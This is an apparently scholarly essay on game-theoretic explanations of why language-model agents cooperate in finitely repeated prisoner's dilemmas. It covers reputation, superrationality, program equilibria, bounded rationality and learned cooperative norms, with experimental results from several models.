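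These limits are loose. In an example with slightly different payoffs, Kreps and colleagues suppose that Column is certain Row plays tit-for-tat. Their formula then allows defection in the last ten rounds, although they would expect it only in the final one. They describe play near the end as very complex and do not solve for it, so the theory gives no exact round in which cooperation should stop. It does predict that self-interested players defect in the last round, when they have no reputation left to protect. Consistent with this, some language models cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

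In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in experiments and found that it predicted people's behavior fairly well.

### Which doubts are enough

Neither player has to believe that the partner is committed to reciprocating. In one variant that Kreps and colleagues describe, Row is almost certainly self-interested and Column almost certainly knows it, but Row is not sure that Column knows. Row then plays tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping that Column is deceived. Column is not deceived but acts as if he were, because that gives him a higher payoff. The result is the same if Row knows that Column knows, but Column is unsure whether Row knows this. In a long enough game, cooperating until near the end is rational as long as Row's self-interest is not common knowledge.

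This result is consistent with Aumann's theorem, which assumes common knowledge of rationality. Even a tiny doubt several layers up in the players' beliefs about each other's rationality violates that assumption, and it changes their behavior for most of the game, though it would hardly matter in most practical decisions.

Some other doubts about a partner are too weak to guarantee cooperation. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as if the standard payoff of 5 for exploitation were less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. If each player suspects the other of having this preference, one equilibrium has them cooperating until the last few rounds, but others have no lasting cooperation. If only one player might have it, both defect throughout. Even a player with this preference would rather defect against a defector, so they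 defect in the last round if their partner is sure to defect then, and backward induction works as usual. A committed tit-for-tat player, by contrast, would cooperate in the last round if their partner had cooperated in the round before.

A language model that had learned in training to reciprocate cooperation in every round would be closer to the committed player. If some models behave this way, a self-interested agent that can't tell whether it is playing one of them has a good reason to cooperate early, even if those models' own cooperation isn't rational.

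Players can also be unsure about the length of the game. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation in a Nash equilibrium. For example, both players might know that they will play ten rounds, but one might be unsure whether the other knows. An experimenter can create this situation by accident because each language model reads only its own prompt. If each prompt gives the number of rounds but doesn't mention that the other agent was told it too, both agents know the number without having common knowledge of it.

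### Playing against a copy

The argument from likeness applies even to a single round. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, proposed an early version in the 1960s. He reasoned that two rational players in the same position should reach the same answer, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and they should choose the better of the two. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter developed the idea in columns for *Scientific American* in the early 1980s and called it "superrationality". A superrational player assumes that the partner is superrational too, and that superrational players make the same choice when they face the same problem. Such players cooperate because mutual cooperation gives each of them a higher payoff than mutual defection.

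The players do not have to be perfectly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the general calculation, in which a player compares the payoffs they would expect given each of their own possible choices. Let *c* be the probability that the partner's choice matches the player's own. Cooperating then brings 3 points with probability *c* and 0 otherwise, while defecting brings 1 with probability *c* and 5 otherwise. Cooperating is better if

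3*c* > *c* + 5(1 − *c*),

which gives *c* > 5/7, or about 71%.

Two agents that run the same language model are an obvious case for this argument, although they won't always make the same move. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and the two agents may have slightly different prompts. Suppose both copies cooperate with the same probability *r* and make their random draws separately. Each can then expect

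3*r*² + 5*r*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² = 1 + 3*r* − *r*²

points, which rises from 1 at *r* = 0 to 3 at *r* = 1. If an agent regards its reasoning as settling *r* for both copies, it should therefore choose to cooperate with certainty, even though random draws can make individual moves differ.

In a ten-round game, the same reasoning applies to every round, including the last. If two copies always make the same choice, they get 30 points each by cooperating throughout and 28 each by defecting only in round 10. But a scripted partner that plays tit-for-tat bases its last move on round 9, so the player's choice in round 10 is no evidence of what the partner will do in that round. Defecting in the last round therefore still earns the player more points against such a partner.

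An agent that follows this argument should therefore cooperate in the last round with a copy and defect against a script, provided it knows which it is playing. It may not be able to tell from the history of play, because after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, a copy and a tit-for-tat script will have made the same moves.

Similarity between the players does little to explain GPT-4's play in the experiments by Akata and colleagues, since the model cooperated as fully with a program that always cooperates as with its own copy. There is also little evidence that similarity leads people to reason their way to cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that human twins cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma more often than strangers do, but finds no suggestion that they do so by reasoning from their similarity.

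### The causal decision theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists hold that a player should judge a choice by its effects. When two players move at the same time, neither can affect the other's move, however alike they are. On this view, a player should use the same probability *x* that the partner cooperates when evaluating both options. Cooperating then yields an expected 3*x* points, and defecting yields 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*, so defecting is better by 1 + *x*. If the partner is a copy that is very likely to cooperate, defecting gains almost 2 points.

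Evidential decision theorists use the probabilities in the 5/7 calculation, which are conditional on the player's own choice. They treat cooperating as evidence that the copy is cooperating too, and count that as a reason to cooperate. Causal decision theorists don't count it as a reason, because the player's choice doesn't affect what the copy does.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized. A player can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one, just as defecting always brings more than cooperating. But people who take one box usually leave with $1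 million. On the evidential calculation, taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. This threshold is lower than 5/7 because $1,000 is so small compared with $1 million.

The philosopher David Lewis argued that each player in a prisoner's dilemma between near-copies faces a Newcomb problem, which means such conflicts may be fairly common. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ in important ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, formal work has clarified each side's assumptions but has not ended the dispute.

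In a one-round game, two causal reasoners get 1 point each, and two evidential reasoners who trust that they are alike get 3 each. The difference may be much smaller in a longer game, where early moves affect later ones and a causal reasoner can therefore cooperate in early rounds to protect its reputation. The two theories differ most clearly in the last round of a game against a known copy.

### Programs that read each other's code

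The causal objection doesn't apply if one player's choice affects the other's. This can happen when the players are computer programs that read each other's source code before moving. The person choosing a program can then change the opponent's move by entering a different program.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes two such programs for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, within a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. An opponent that defects cannot exploit either program.

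Two FairBots cooperate with each other rather than waiting for each other forever. If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the statement true. The formal system can itself prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. *Math for AI safety* notes that researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer in the proof language Lean.

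FairBot can cooperate with programs that are not copies of it, so this route to cooperation doesn't require the agents to be alike. But it does require them to know far more about each other than they do in a typical language model experiment, where agents see each other's past moves but not how the other decides.

### What "reasonably reasoning" agents can guarantee

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves a theorem about AI agents that learn about each other during a game. Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs about the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule and its plan eventually becomes close to the best one given those beliefs. The agent must also start with beliefs that don't rule out what the others actually do.

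Kang proves that if all players are like this, play almost surely comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game and stays close. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The agents need no special training for the game. They can even draw one guess about the opponent's strategy at random from their beliefs and play the best reply to it. As they learn, guesses that would lead to a bad reply become rare.

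The theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which players discount future payoffs. There, permanent defection is an equilibrium as well as cooperation, so the result does not imply that agents will cooperate. Kang's experiments show the difference. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played a prisoner's dilemma with 200 guaranteed rounds and then a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Kang compared three methods over 20 games each:

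| Method | Rounds 190–200 spent in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Choose a move directly, with the model's reasoning switched off | 0% |
| Predict the partner's next move, then choose | 0% |
| Infer the partner's strategy, then simulate possible replies | 99.5% |

In all three conditions, Kang prompted the model to expect a partner who cooperates and punishes exploitation for three rounds. In the successful condition, Qwen only named the partner's likely strategy, and a separate program simulated the replies and picked the move. The high score therefore shows that a model combined with a planner can sustain cooperation once it has a favorable belief about its partner. It is little evidence of whether Qwen would form that belief or make the plan unaided. When Kang hid the payoffs, so that the agents had to learn them from noisy results, the planner's score fell to 72.7%.

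The theorem doesn't extend to known horizons. Kang uses finite games in the proof only as an intermediate step, cutting an infinite game off at a distant round after which discounted payoffs hardly matter. The theorem also doesn't limit how long play takes to converge, so a ten-round game might end first. Kang describes matched games of fixed length as a comparison, but reports scores only for games with a random end. Even if a similar theorem held for a known horizon, convergence to an exact Nash equilibrium would mean mutual defection.

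## The view that cooperation shows limited reasoning

The theories so far assume that players can work out everything that follows from their beliefs. Players who can't, or don't bother to, may cooperate even when they know which round is last, without a special partner or an unusual decision theory. Economists use the term bounded rationality for decision making limited by short look-ahead, noise, memory or the effort of thinking. Formal models of these limits differ on when cooperation should end. Some researchers have also suggested that language models cooperate because they recall a stock answer for a type of game instead of working one out.

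### A few steps of reasoning

Backward induction over ten rounds takes ten steps, and a player might take only some of them. Suppose a player looks only at the current round and the next two, and plays grim trigger until those include the last round. That happens in round 8, so the player works backwards from round 10 and defects in all three remaining rounds. A player who looks one round further ahead starts defecting in round 7. Each extra round of look-ahead moves the first defection one round earlier.

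Level-k reasoning leads to the same pattern. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes a level-0 player as one who forms no beliefs about others and follows a fixed rule. A level-*k* player believes that its partner is at level *k* − 1 and plays the best reply to that partner's strategy. If level 0 plays grim trigger, each higher level takes one more step of the unravelling described earlier, so a level-*k* player starts to defect in round 11 − *k*.

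| Level | First defection | Points each when two such players meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 30 |
| 1 | Round 10 | 28 |
| 2 | Round 9 | 26 |
| 3 | Round 8 | 24 |
| 10 | Round 1 | 10 |

A player who thinks one step further than their partner scores higher. A level-3 player, for example, gets 28 points when playing a level-2 player, who gets 23. But if both players think further, they both end up with less. The number of rounds with defection depends on the players' level and not on the length of the game, so two level-3 players would cooperate in 97 rounds of a 100-round game.

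The pattern also depends on what level 0 does. If the level-0 player always cooperated, or chose at random, its moves would not depend on what level 1 did. Level 1 would then defect in every round, and so would every higher level. Level-k reasoning can therefore explain when cooperation breaks down, but only on the assumption that the level-0 player reciprocates.

Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) show in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* that players who reason only a few steps can outcompete those who reason further, even if thinking takes no effort. They simulated a population of level-k reasoners playing a centipede game in which the sum doubles at every move. More successful strategies spread by imitation, and each step of reasoning could go wrong, so players who took more steps accumulated more errors.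 With the error rate fitted to one set of human experiments, level-1 reasoners took over the population when selection was strong. With a lower rate fitted to another set, 60 to 68% of the population reasoned at level 2. The most successful players tended to err towards stopping later, and the strategy of taking the money as early as possible never displaced the others.

Shallow reasoning is a less convincing explanation for cooperation by recent language models. Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on four one-round games in which successive levels of reasoning lead to different moves. In one game, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and get what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level 0 player asks for 70, a level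 1 player for 68, a level 2 player for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

When the prompt described the opponent's level, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen chose exactly the right number in about 90% of trials. Sonnet did so in 49%, but it was within one level of the right answer in 99%. When it missed, its individual best replies were correct, but it took the wrong number of steps, usually one too few. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, stopping one step short would mean defecting from round 2 instead of round 1. If one of these models cooperates until round 9, it is unlikely to be because it can't chain best replies.

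### Settling for nearly the best

The economist Roy Radner considered players who can see a profitable deviation but ignore it if the gain is small. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002) describe the idea and its main weakness in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*. Strategies form an epsilon-equilibrium if no player could gain more than a small amount, ε, by switching. When two grim trigger players meet for ten rounds, a player who defects in the last round earns 32 points instead of 30. They will cooperate throughout if each tolerates missing out on 2 points over the game, or 0.2 per round. In a 100-round game the possible gain is still 2 points, so a tolerance of 0.02 per round is enough. However small the tolerance per round, cooperation is an approximate equilibrium if the game is long enough.

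This calculation is weak because it measures the gain from the start of the game. By round 10, the player is choosing between 5 points and 3, and the difference no longer looks small. Mailath and colleagues propose judging each deviation at the moment when the player would make it. In their example, a prisoner's dilemma with discounted payoffs, defecting always gains 1 point in the current round. Cooperation can pass Radner's test with a tiny tolerance when deviations are judged from the start, but when they are judged at the moment of choice, only constant defection passes unless the players tolerate a loss of at least 1 point.

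Radner also considered a compromise, in which players look at their average payoff over the remaining rounds. With the standard payoffs and *m* rounds left, a gain of 2 points is worth 2/*m* per round. Players with a tolerance of 0.5 can therefore cooperate while at least four rounds remain. In a ten-round game, they can cooperate through round 7 and defect in the last three. With a tolerance of 0.2, they can cooperate only in round 1 of a ten-round game, but in the first 91 rounds of a 100-round game.

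Constant defection is also an epsilon-equilibrium at any tolerance. The theory therefore allows players who accept near-best payoffs to cooperate, but does not predict that they will. It also does not explain why a language model told to earn as many points as possible would pass up 2 guaranteed points.

### Machines that cannot count the rounds

Game theorists model limited memory with finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's latest move determines the next state. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, draws the machines for some familiar strategies. Constant cooperation takes one state, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger take two.

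Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth takes ten states, because the machine has to count the rounds. If it returned to an earlier state while the partner kept cooperating, it would repeat the same moves and never defect. Suppose neither player's machine can have more than nine states. Against grim trigger, such a machine can first defect in round 9 at the latest, which earns the same 30 points as cooperating throughout. Two grim trigger machines are therefore in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate even in round 10.

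Abraham Neyman proved a more general theorem in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, states that for any positive whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and each machine has between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/*k* of the payoff for mutual cooperation. The players in this equilibrium choose between machines at random.

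If a game of 10,000 rounds is long enough, the theorem for *k* = 2 would cover machines with 100 to 100 million states. Many of these machines have enough states to count to 10,000, but in this kind of equilibrium the players follow such complicated patterns of moves that tracking them uses up the states they would need for counting.

The result fails for very large machines. Neyman shows that if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, at a high enough rate, the equilibria are the same as with no limit on states, so the players always defect. In a ten-round game, a machine with 1,023 states can carry out any strategy, using one state for each sequence of moves that the partner could have made so far.

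Limits on complexity can also undermine cooperation, as Rubinstein's own result for infinitely repeated games shows. His players care first about their average payoff and then about using as few states as possible. If two grim trigger machines meet, neither ever uses its punishing state, so each player can drop that state without losing any points. But the other player can then gain by defecting, because the machine can no longer punish. Rubinstein proves that full cooperation is not a solution of this game, even though it is an equilibrium of the ordinary infinitely repeated game.

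Neither result fits a language model whose prompt includes "round 10 of 10". Neyman mentions automata whose moves can depend on the number of the current round as well as on their internal state. Such a machine doesn't have to count, so it needs only two states to play grim trigger for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. A lack of memory could matter if the prompt gave the total number of rounds but not the current one, and showed only the last few moves. Even then, the game would have to be long. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* cites a theorem by Lacôte about games that limit the length of the shortest program for a player's strategy. Cooperation is possible if and only if the limit for one player is much smaller than the number of rounds. In a ten-round game, a limit that small would rule out almost every program.

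### Noisy choices

In quantal response models, players choose better actions more often but not always. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, use the standard logit version, which goes back to work by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995. If *U*(C) and *U*(D) are the expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting, the probability of cooperating is

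*P*(C) = exp(λ*U*(C)) / [exp(λ*U*(C)) + exp(λ*U*(D))].

The parameter λ measures how strongly a player's choices depend on payoffs. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the better action.

If the partner cooperates in round 10 with probability *q*, defecting is worth 1 + *q* points more than cooperating, as in the causal decision theorist's calculation. Putting this into the formula gives

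*P*(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 + *q*))).

Since λ is never negative, the exponential is at least 1 and *P*(C) is at most 1/2. The player cooperates half the time only if λ = 0, when payoffs don't influence the choice. In a quantal response equilibrium both players correctly anticipate each other's noise, so *q* = *P*(C) when they are equally noisy. Solving for *q* gives a last-round cooperation rate of 34% at λ = 0.5, 23% at λ = 1 and 10% at λ = 2.

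The same rates apply in every earlier round, because backward induction still works when moves are noisy. Noise in each move should therefore produce a low, steady rate of cooperation rather than a high rate that collapses near the end.

Early cooperation can be more common if the noise affects the choice between complete strategies, but the chance of cooperating in round 10 still can't exceed 50%. For every strategy that cooperates in that round after a given history, another strategy differs only by defecting there, earns at least as much, and is therefore at least as likely to be chosen. If a model usually cooperates when it knows the round is the last, noise in how it pursues its own points can't explain this. The model must be responding to something besides those points, or it has misunderstood the game.

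Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn against treating λ as a measure of a model's rationality, because its value also depends on the units of the payoffs and on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its words. They examined 1,855 games played by seven models. In a bluffing game, assuming that each model bluffs at its own constant rate predicted new choices at least as well as any quantal response model they tried. Some apparent noise came from the test software, which had replaced empty answers with fixed moves. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates were 89 to 95% through the last round. This doesn't conflict with the 50% limit, because the prompts never gave the number of rounds.

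Changing the stakes offers a better test. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, and versions that multiply all four by the same factor. If λ stays at 1, two noisy players should cooperate in a known last round 10% of the time with the original payoffs and 43% of the time with payoffs a tenth as large. Players who ignore gains below a fixed number of points should also defect more as the stakes rise. If a model cooperates at the same rate at every multiplier, neither explanation can account for that without further assumptions.

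### Recalling an answer instead of computing one

In all these models, the player works something out from the payoffs. A language model may not need to, because its training text contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Teo (2026) defends this view most directly in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, arguing that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that training has tied to a category of game and uses it in every round. The categories can be fairly narrow. For example, a model might associate an indefinite horizon with cooperation and a finite one with defection, yet not use the fact that the current round is the last. Teo's evidence comes from small and medium-sized Qwen 2.5 models, and he accepts that larger ones may be capable of backward induction.

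*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about tests in general. Models score well on named games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, but their equilibria have appeared in training text thousands of times. According to Zhang and Sarkar, performance drops sharply on freshly generated payoff tables. They also cite an experiment by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the usual strategy after a change in payoffs moved the equilibrium.

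We can't use the hypothesis to predict play in the prisoner's dilemma until we know which answer a model has stored. Textbooks recommend defecting when the horizon is known, while accounts of Axelrod's tournaments praise tit-for-tat. A model could have learned either, and which one it recalls might depend on the prompt's wording. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that reframing the prompt in their bluffing game raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 65%, though Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

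Researchers can test for recall by separating a game's payoffs from its familiar features. They can keep the game's name but lower the standard payoff of 5 to 2 and the payoff of 1 to −1. Cooperating then earns more whatever the partner does, so a model that still defects in the last round is probably repeating a textbook answer. Researchers can also do the opposite and present the original payoffs in an unfamiliar story. If the model then defects in round 7 of 7 and in round 10 of 10, but cooperates in round 7 of 10, it must be using the round number and not just the fact that the game is finite, which would count against recall.

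There is evidence against the strongest version of this view, that models never compute. Zhang and Sarkar invented a game for five players in a ring, each of whom picks a number from 1 to 20. A player gets bonuses for being exactly 3 below one neighbor or exactly 7 above the other. The correct answers for successive levels of reasoning start at 20, 17, 14 and 11 and then jump to 18, so a model can't find them by continuing a simple pattern. When given a description of the other players' level, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen still gave the exact answer in 71 to 87% of trials. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* reports that models can learn to compute equilibria. After training on random payoff tables, they gave nearly the same answers when the order of the actions or the scale of the payoffs changed, and they could handle games of other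 sizes.

These results don't rule out recall in the prisoner's dilemma itself. A model may calculate its move in an unfamiliar game but use a stored answer in a game as famous as the prisoner's dilemma.

### Having an ability and using it

The main objection to explaining cooperation by limited reasoning is that current models can plainly do the reasoning. The ten steps of the induction are short, and nine of them are nearly identical. Many models can recite the argument on request, and the best ones solve far harder mathematical problems.

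Defenders of the view can reply that a model may have an ability without using it unprompted. A model prompted for a move in round 1, rather than a proof about round 10, may answer without considering the end of the game. Zhang and Sarkar's experiments show how large the difference can be. In one condition, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves, without a description. Even when those moves contained little noise, accuracy fell to between 10 and 18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game, although it stayed above 80% in the game of asking for 50 to 70 points.

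The models were more accurate when their written reasoning covered what the opponent expected of them. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% in trials with such reasoning and 19% in the others, but only 6% of its trials included it. DeepSeek's accuracy was 21% with such reasoning and 10% without it, and 66% of its trials included it. This doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the higher accuracy, since the models may have reasoned this way more often in easier trials.

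Some failures came after the models had done the difficult part, which was identifying the opponent. At the deepest level of the game in which players ask for 50 to 70 points, the models identified the opponent almost perfectly, so they should have asked for 50. In 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 instead, the choice of a player who doesn't reason about the opponent at all.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found a similar weakness in six older models. In one test, people and models played a version of rock-paper-scissors against a program that followed a fixed rule. After a loss the program repeated its move, and after a win it switched to the move its last one would have beaten. People exploited this and won about six more rounds than the program on average, while the models won about six fewer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worst, with about 20 fewer wins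 than the program. But the models did better than people against another simple program.

This reply preserves the view but makes it easier to test. If a model cooperates only because it hasn't thought about the last round, prompting it to think about that round should change its play, provided that its only goal is to score points. Its written reasoning can provide further evidence, and some researchers extract search trees from this reasoning to see how far ahead a model looked. If a model correctly works through the induction for the game it is playing, accepts that defecting would earn more, and still cooperates, limited reasoning can't explain its choice.

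## The view that cooperation is a learned norm

A language model may calculate that defecting in the last round would earn it more points, yet still cooperate. Some researchers attribute this to training. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, much of which presents loyalty to a partner as right. They then adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Either stage could make the model inclined to cooperate even when doing so brings no future gain. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for some Claude models, meaning that they value it for its own sake, but concedes that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction.

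Human writing alone doesn't determine how a model plays. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on 121 one-round games that people had also played. Llama 3.1 8B came close to the human pattern of cooperation, while Qwen 2.5 7B stayed near the Nash equilibrium. Llama did so only when the prompt led it through the reasoning and a second model filtered its answers. When the prompt asked only for a choice, Llama cooperated almost at random.

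### Points in a prompt and payoffs in a game

In game theory, a payoff represents how much a player wants an outcome, for whatever reason. The points in a prompt are numbers that an experimenter attaches to outcomes. The argument for defecting in round 10 assumes that a player would rather get 5 points by exploiting a partner than 3 by cooperating. A model that prefers to cooperate for 3 isn't playing a prisoner's dilemma, even though the table of points looks like one. Its cooperation is consistent with rational choice, and the prediction of constant defection doesn't apply to it.

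But many prompts tell the model to earn as many points as it can, which seems to make points the goal. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment with open models from the Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families. The models played 100 rounds with moves called blue and yellow, and the prompt told them to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points over all rounds". A model that cooperates under this prompt may have a disposition learned in training that outweighs the instruction. Or it may have failed to work out which move earns more, especially when it has to answer with a single letter, as these models did.

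### What makes a rule a social norm

People use the word "norm" both for what most people do and for what they think others ought to do. Bicchieri defines a social norm more narrowly in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some people also need to believe that others might reward or punish them.

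The preference has to be conditional on what others do and expect. Brushing one's teeth every morning is a habit and not a social norm, because people would carry on if everybody else stopped. Most people would also refuse to kill whatever others did, which makes that a moral rule. Telling the truth can be a social norm, since a person who normally does so might stop if everyone else lied. On Bicchieri's account, people don't have to think any of this through. A situation can trigger a norm automatically, and the beliefs behind it may show only when something challenges them. We can therefore ask whether a language model's cooperation responds to evidence about what others do and expect, without first settling whether it has beliefs in the human sense.

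It is less clear what others expect of an AI agent. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people apply different norms to a language model acting on someone's behalf than to a person. In two games about dividing money, people thought a model making the first or only decision should be neither ungenerous nor too generous. A model that learned the human norm perfectly might therefore break the norm its users apply to it. Most claims about AI agents need only the looser idea of a cooperative norm. This is a learned disposition to cooperate that does not depend on future gain, though it often depends on others cooperating too.

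### How a norm changes the last round

*The Rules We Live By* also expresses the idea as a formula. When one player breaks a norm, both players' payoffs fall by *k* times the victim's loss, where *k* measures how sensitive each player is to the norm. With the standard payoffs, a cooperator whose partner defects gets 0 points instead of 3, so defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 3*k*. Cooperating instead is worth 3, so the player cooperates if *k* > 2/3. Cooperating with a defector is worth −3*k* and defecting is worth 1, so the player never cooperates with someone who is sure to defect.

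If *k* is 1 for both players, the table becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria, so backward induction no longer forces defection in round 10. If two players know this about each other, they can cooperate in all ten rounds in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

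They may still defect at the end if they don't trust each other. Suppose a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *q*. By the two rows of the table, cooperation is better if 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* > 4/5. With *k* = 2 the player needs only 64% confidence, but no value of *k* brings the threshold down to 50%. Nine rounds of mutual cooperation may not make the player confident enough, because a self-interested partner could also have cooperated that long to protect a reputation. Bicchieri makes this point herself, citing Kreps and colleagues. So a model that defects in the last round could be following a cooperative norm but doubting that its partner will cooperate.

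### Care, reciprocity and compliance

Three dispositions can lead an agent to give up points by cooperating. It may care about the partner's payoff. It may reciprocate, cooperating with those who cooperate. Or it may cooperate whatever the partner does or receives, either because it treats cooperation as a fixed rule or because it thinks whoever wrote the prompt wants it to, which is a kind of compliance.

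We can separate care from reciprocity by looking at the last round. Suppose an agent adds *a* times its partner's points to its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if *a* > 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so the agent cooperates if *a* > 1/4. The second threshold is lower because the agent gives up only 1 point to give a defector 4, but gives up 2 to give a cooperator 3.

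| Disposition | Last move against a cooperator | Last move against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Care, *a* below 1/4 | Defect | Defect |
| Care, *a* between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Care, *a* above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Reciprocity | Cooperate | Defect |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate |

With these payoffs, caring about the other player, however much, won't make an agent cooperate only with cooperators. An agent that cooperates only with cooperators in the last round is therefore reciprocating. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, note that some economic theories of fairness describe players who act fairly if they believe others will. Under a social norm, players also believe that others think they ought to act fairly.

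Some recent models fit the pattern of reciprocity. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner cooperated and in 4.5% of rounds after its partner defected. But these figures cover whole games, and a purely self-interested player also has reason to reciprocate in early rounds.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, provide a cleaner comparison. Their models played 20 rounds against scripted partners, for payoffs that were 2 points higher than the standard ones throughout, which leaves both thresholds unchanged. A generous script always rewarded cooperation and tolerated some defection, while an extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. In the last round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners, unlike GPT-5.2, which always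 defected. Against extortionate partners, the models generally defected. Sonnet's choices are hard to explain by care for the partner's points alone.

In Affonso's experiments, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after its partner cooperated (14.3% of rounds) than after its partner defected (22.2%). Affonso writes that this matches no known heuristic, but a moderate concern for the partner, with *a* between 1/4 and 2/3, would push play in that direction if the model predicted that partners would repeat their moves. The evidence for this explanation is weak because both rates are low and come from several games with different payoffs.

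The payoffs matter a great deal. In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues studied in detail, the same calculation gives thresholds of 1/4 with a cooperator and 1 with a defector. An agent that values its partner's points at half its own would therefore cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, just as a reciprocator would. So we can't tell from GPT-4's unforgiving play in that game which disposition it had.

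### Explaining everything after the fact

Critics can object that once we know a result, we can always find a norm to explain it. If a model cooperates, we can say it follows a norm of cooperation, and if it defects, a norm of self-interest. But people may in fact have norms of self-interest. *Self-interested behaviour as a social norm* (2020) argues that the vocabulary of microeconomics can lead people to follow different norms.

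Even a well-defined pattern of play can have several explanations. For example, an agent may dislike unequal scores and subtract *b* times the gap between its points and its partner's. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 5 − 5*b*, so the agent prefers mutual cooperation if *b* > 2/5. It always defects against a defector. In a one-round game, an agent with *b* > 2/5 therefore makes the same choices as a reciprocator.

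A defender of the view can answer by estimating an agent's preferences in one game and using them to predict its play in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. The models played three games of one to five rounds, in which they contributed to a common fund, tried to avert a shared loss or managed a shared resource. The prompt included the partner's rule, which removed one source of uncertainty about the model's beliefs. Abels and colleagues then estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They also estimated several kinds of error, such as looking only one round ahead or choosing at random.

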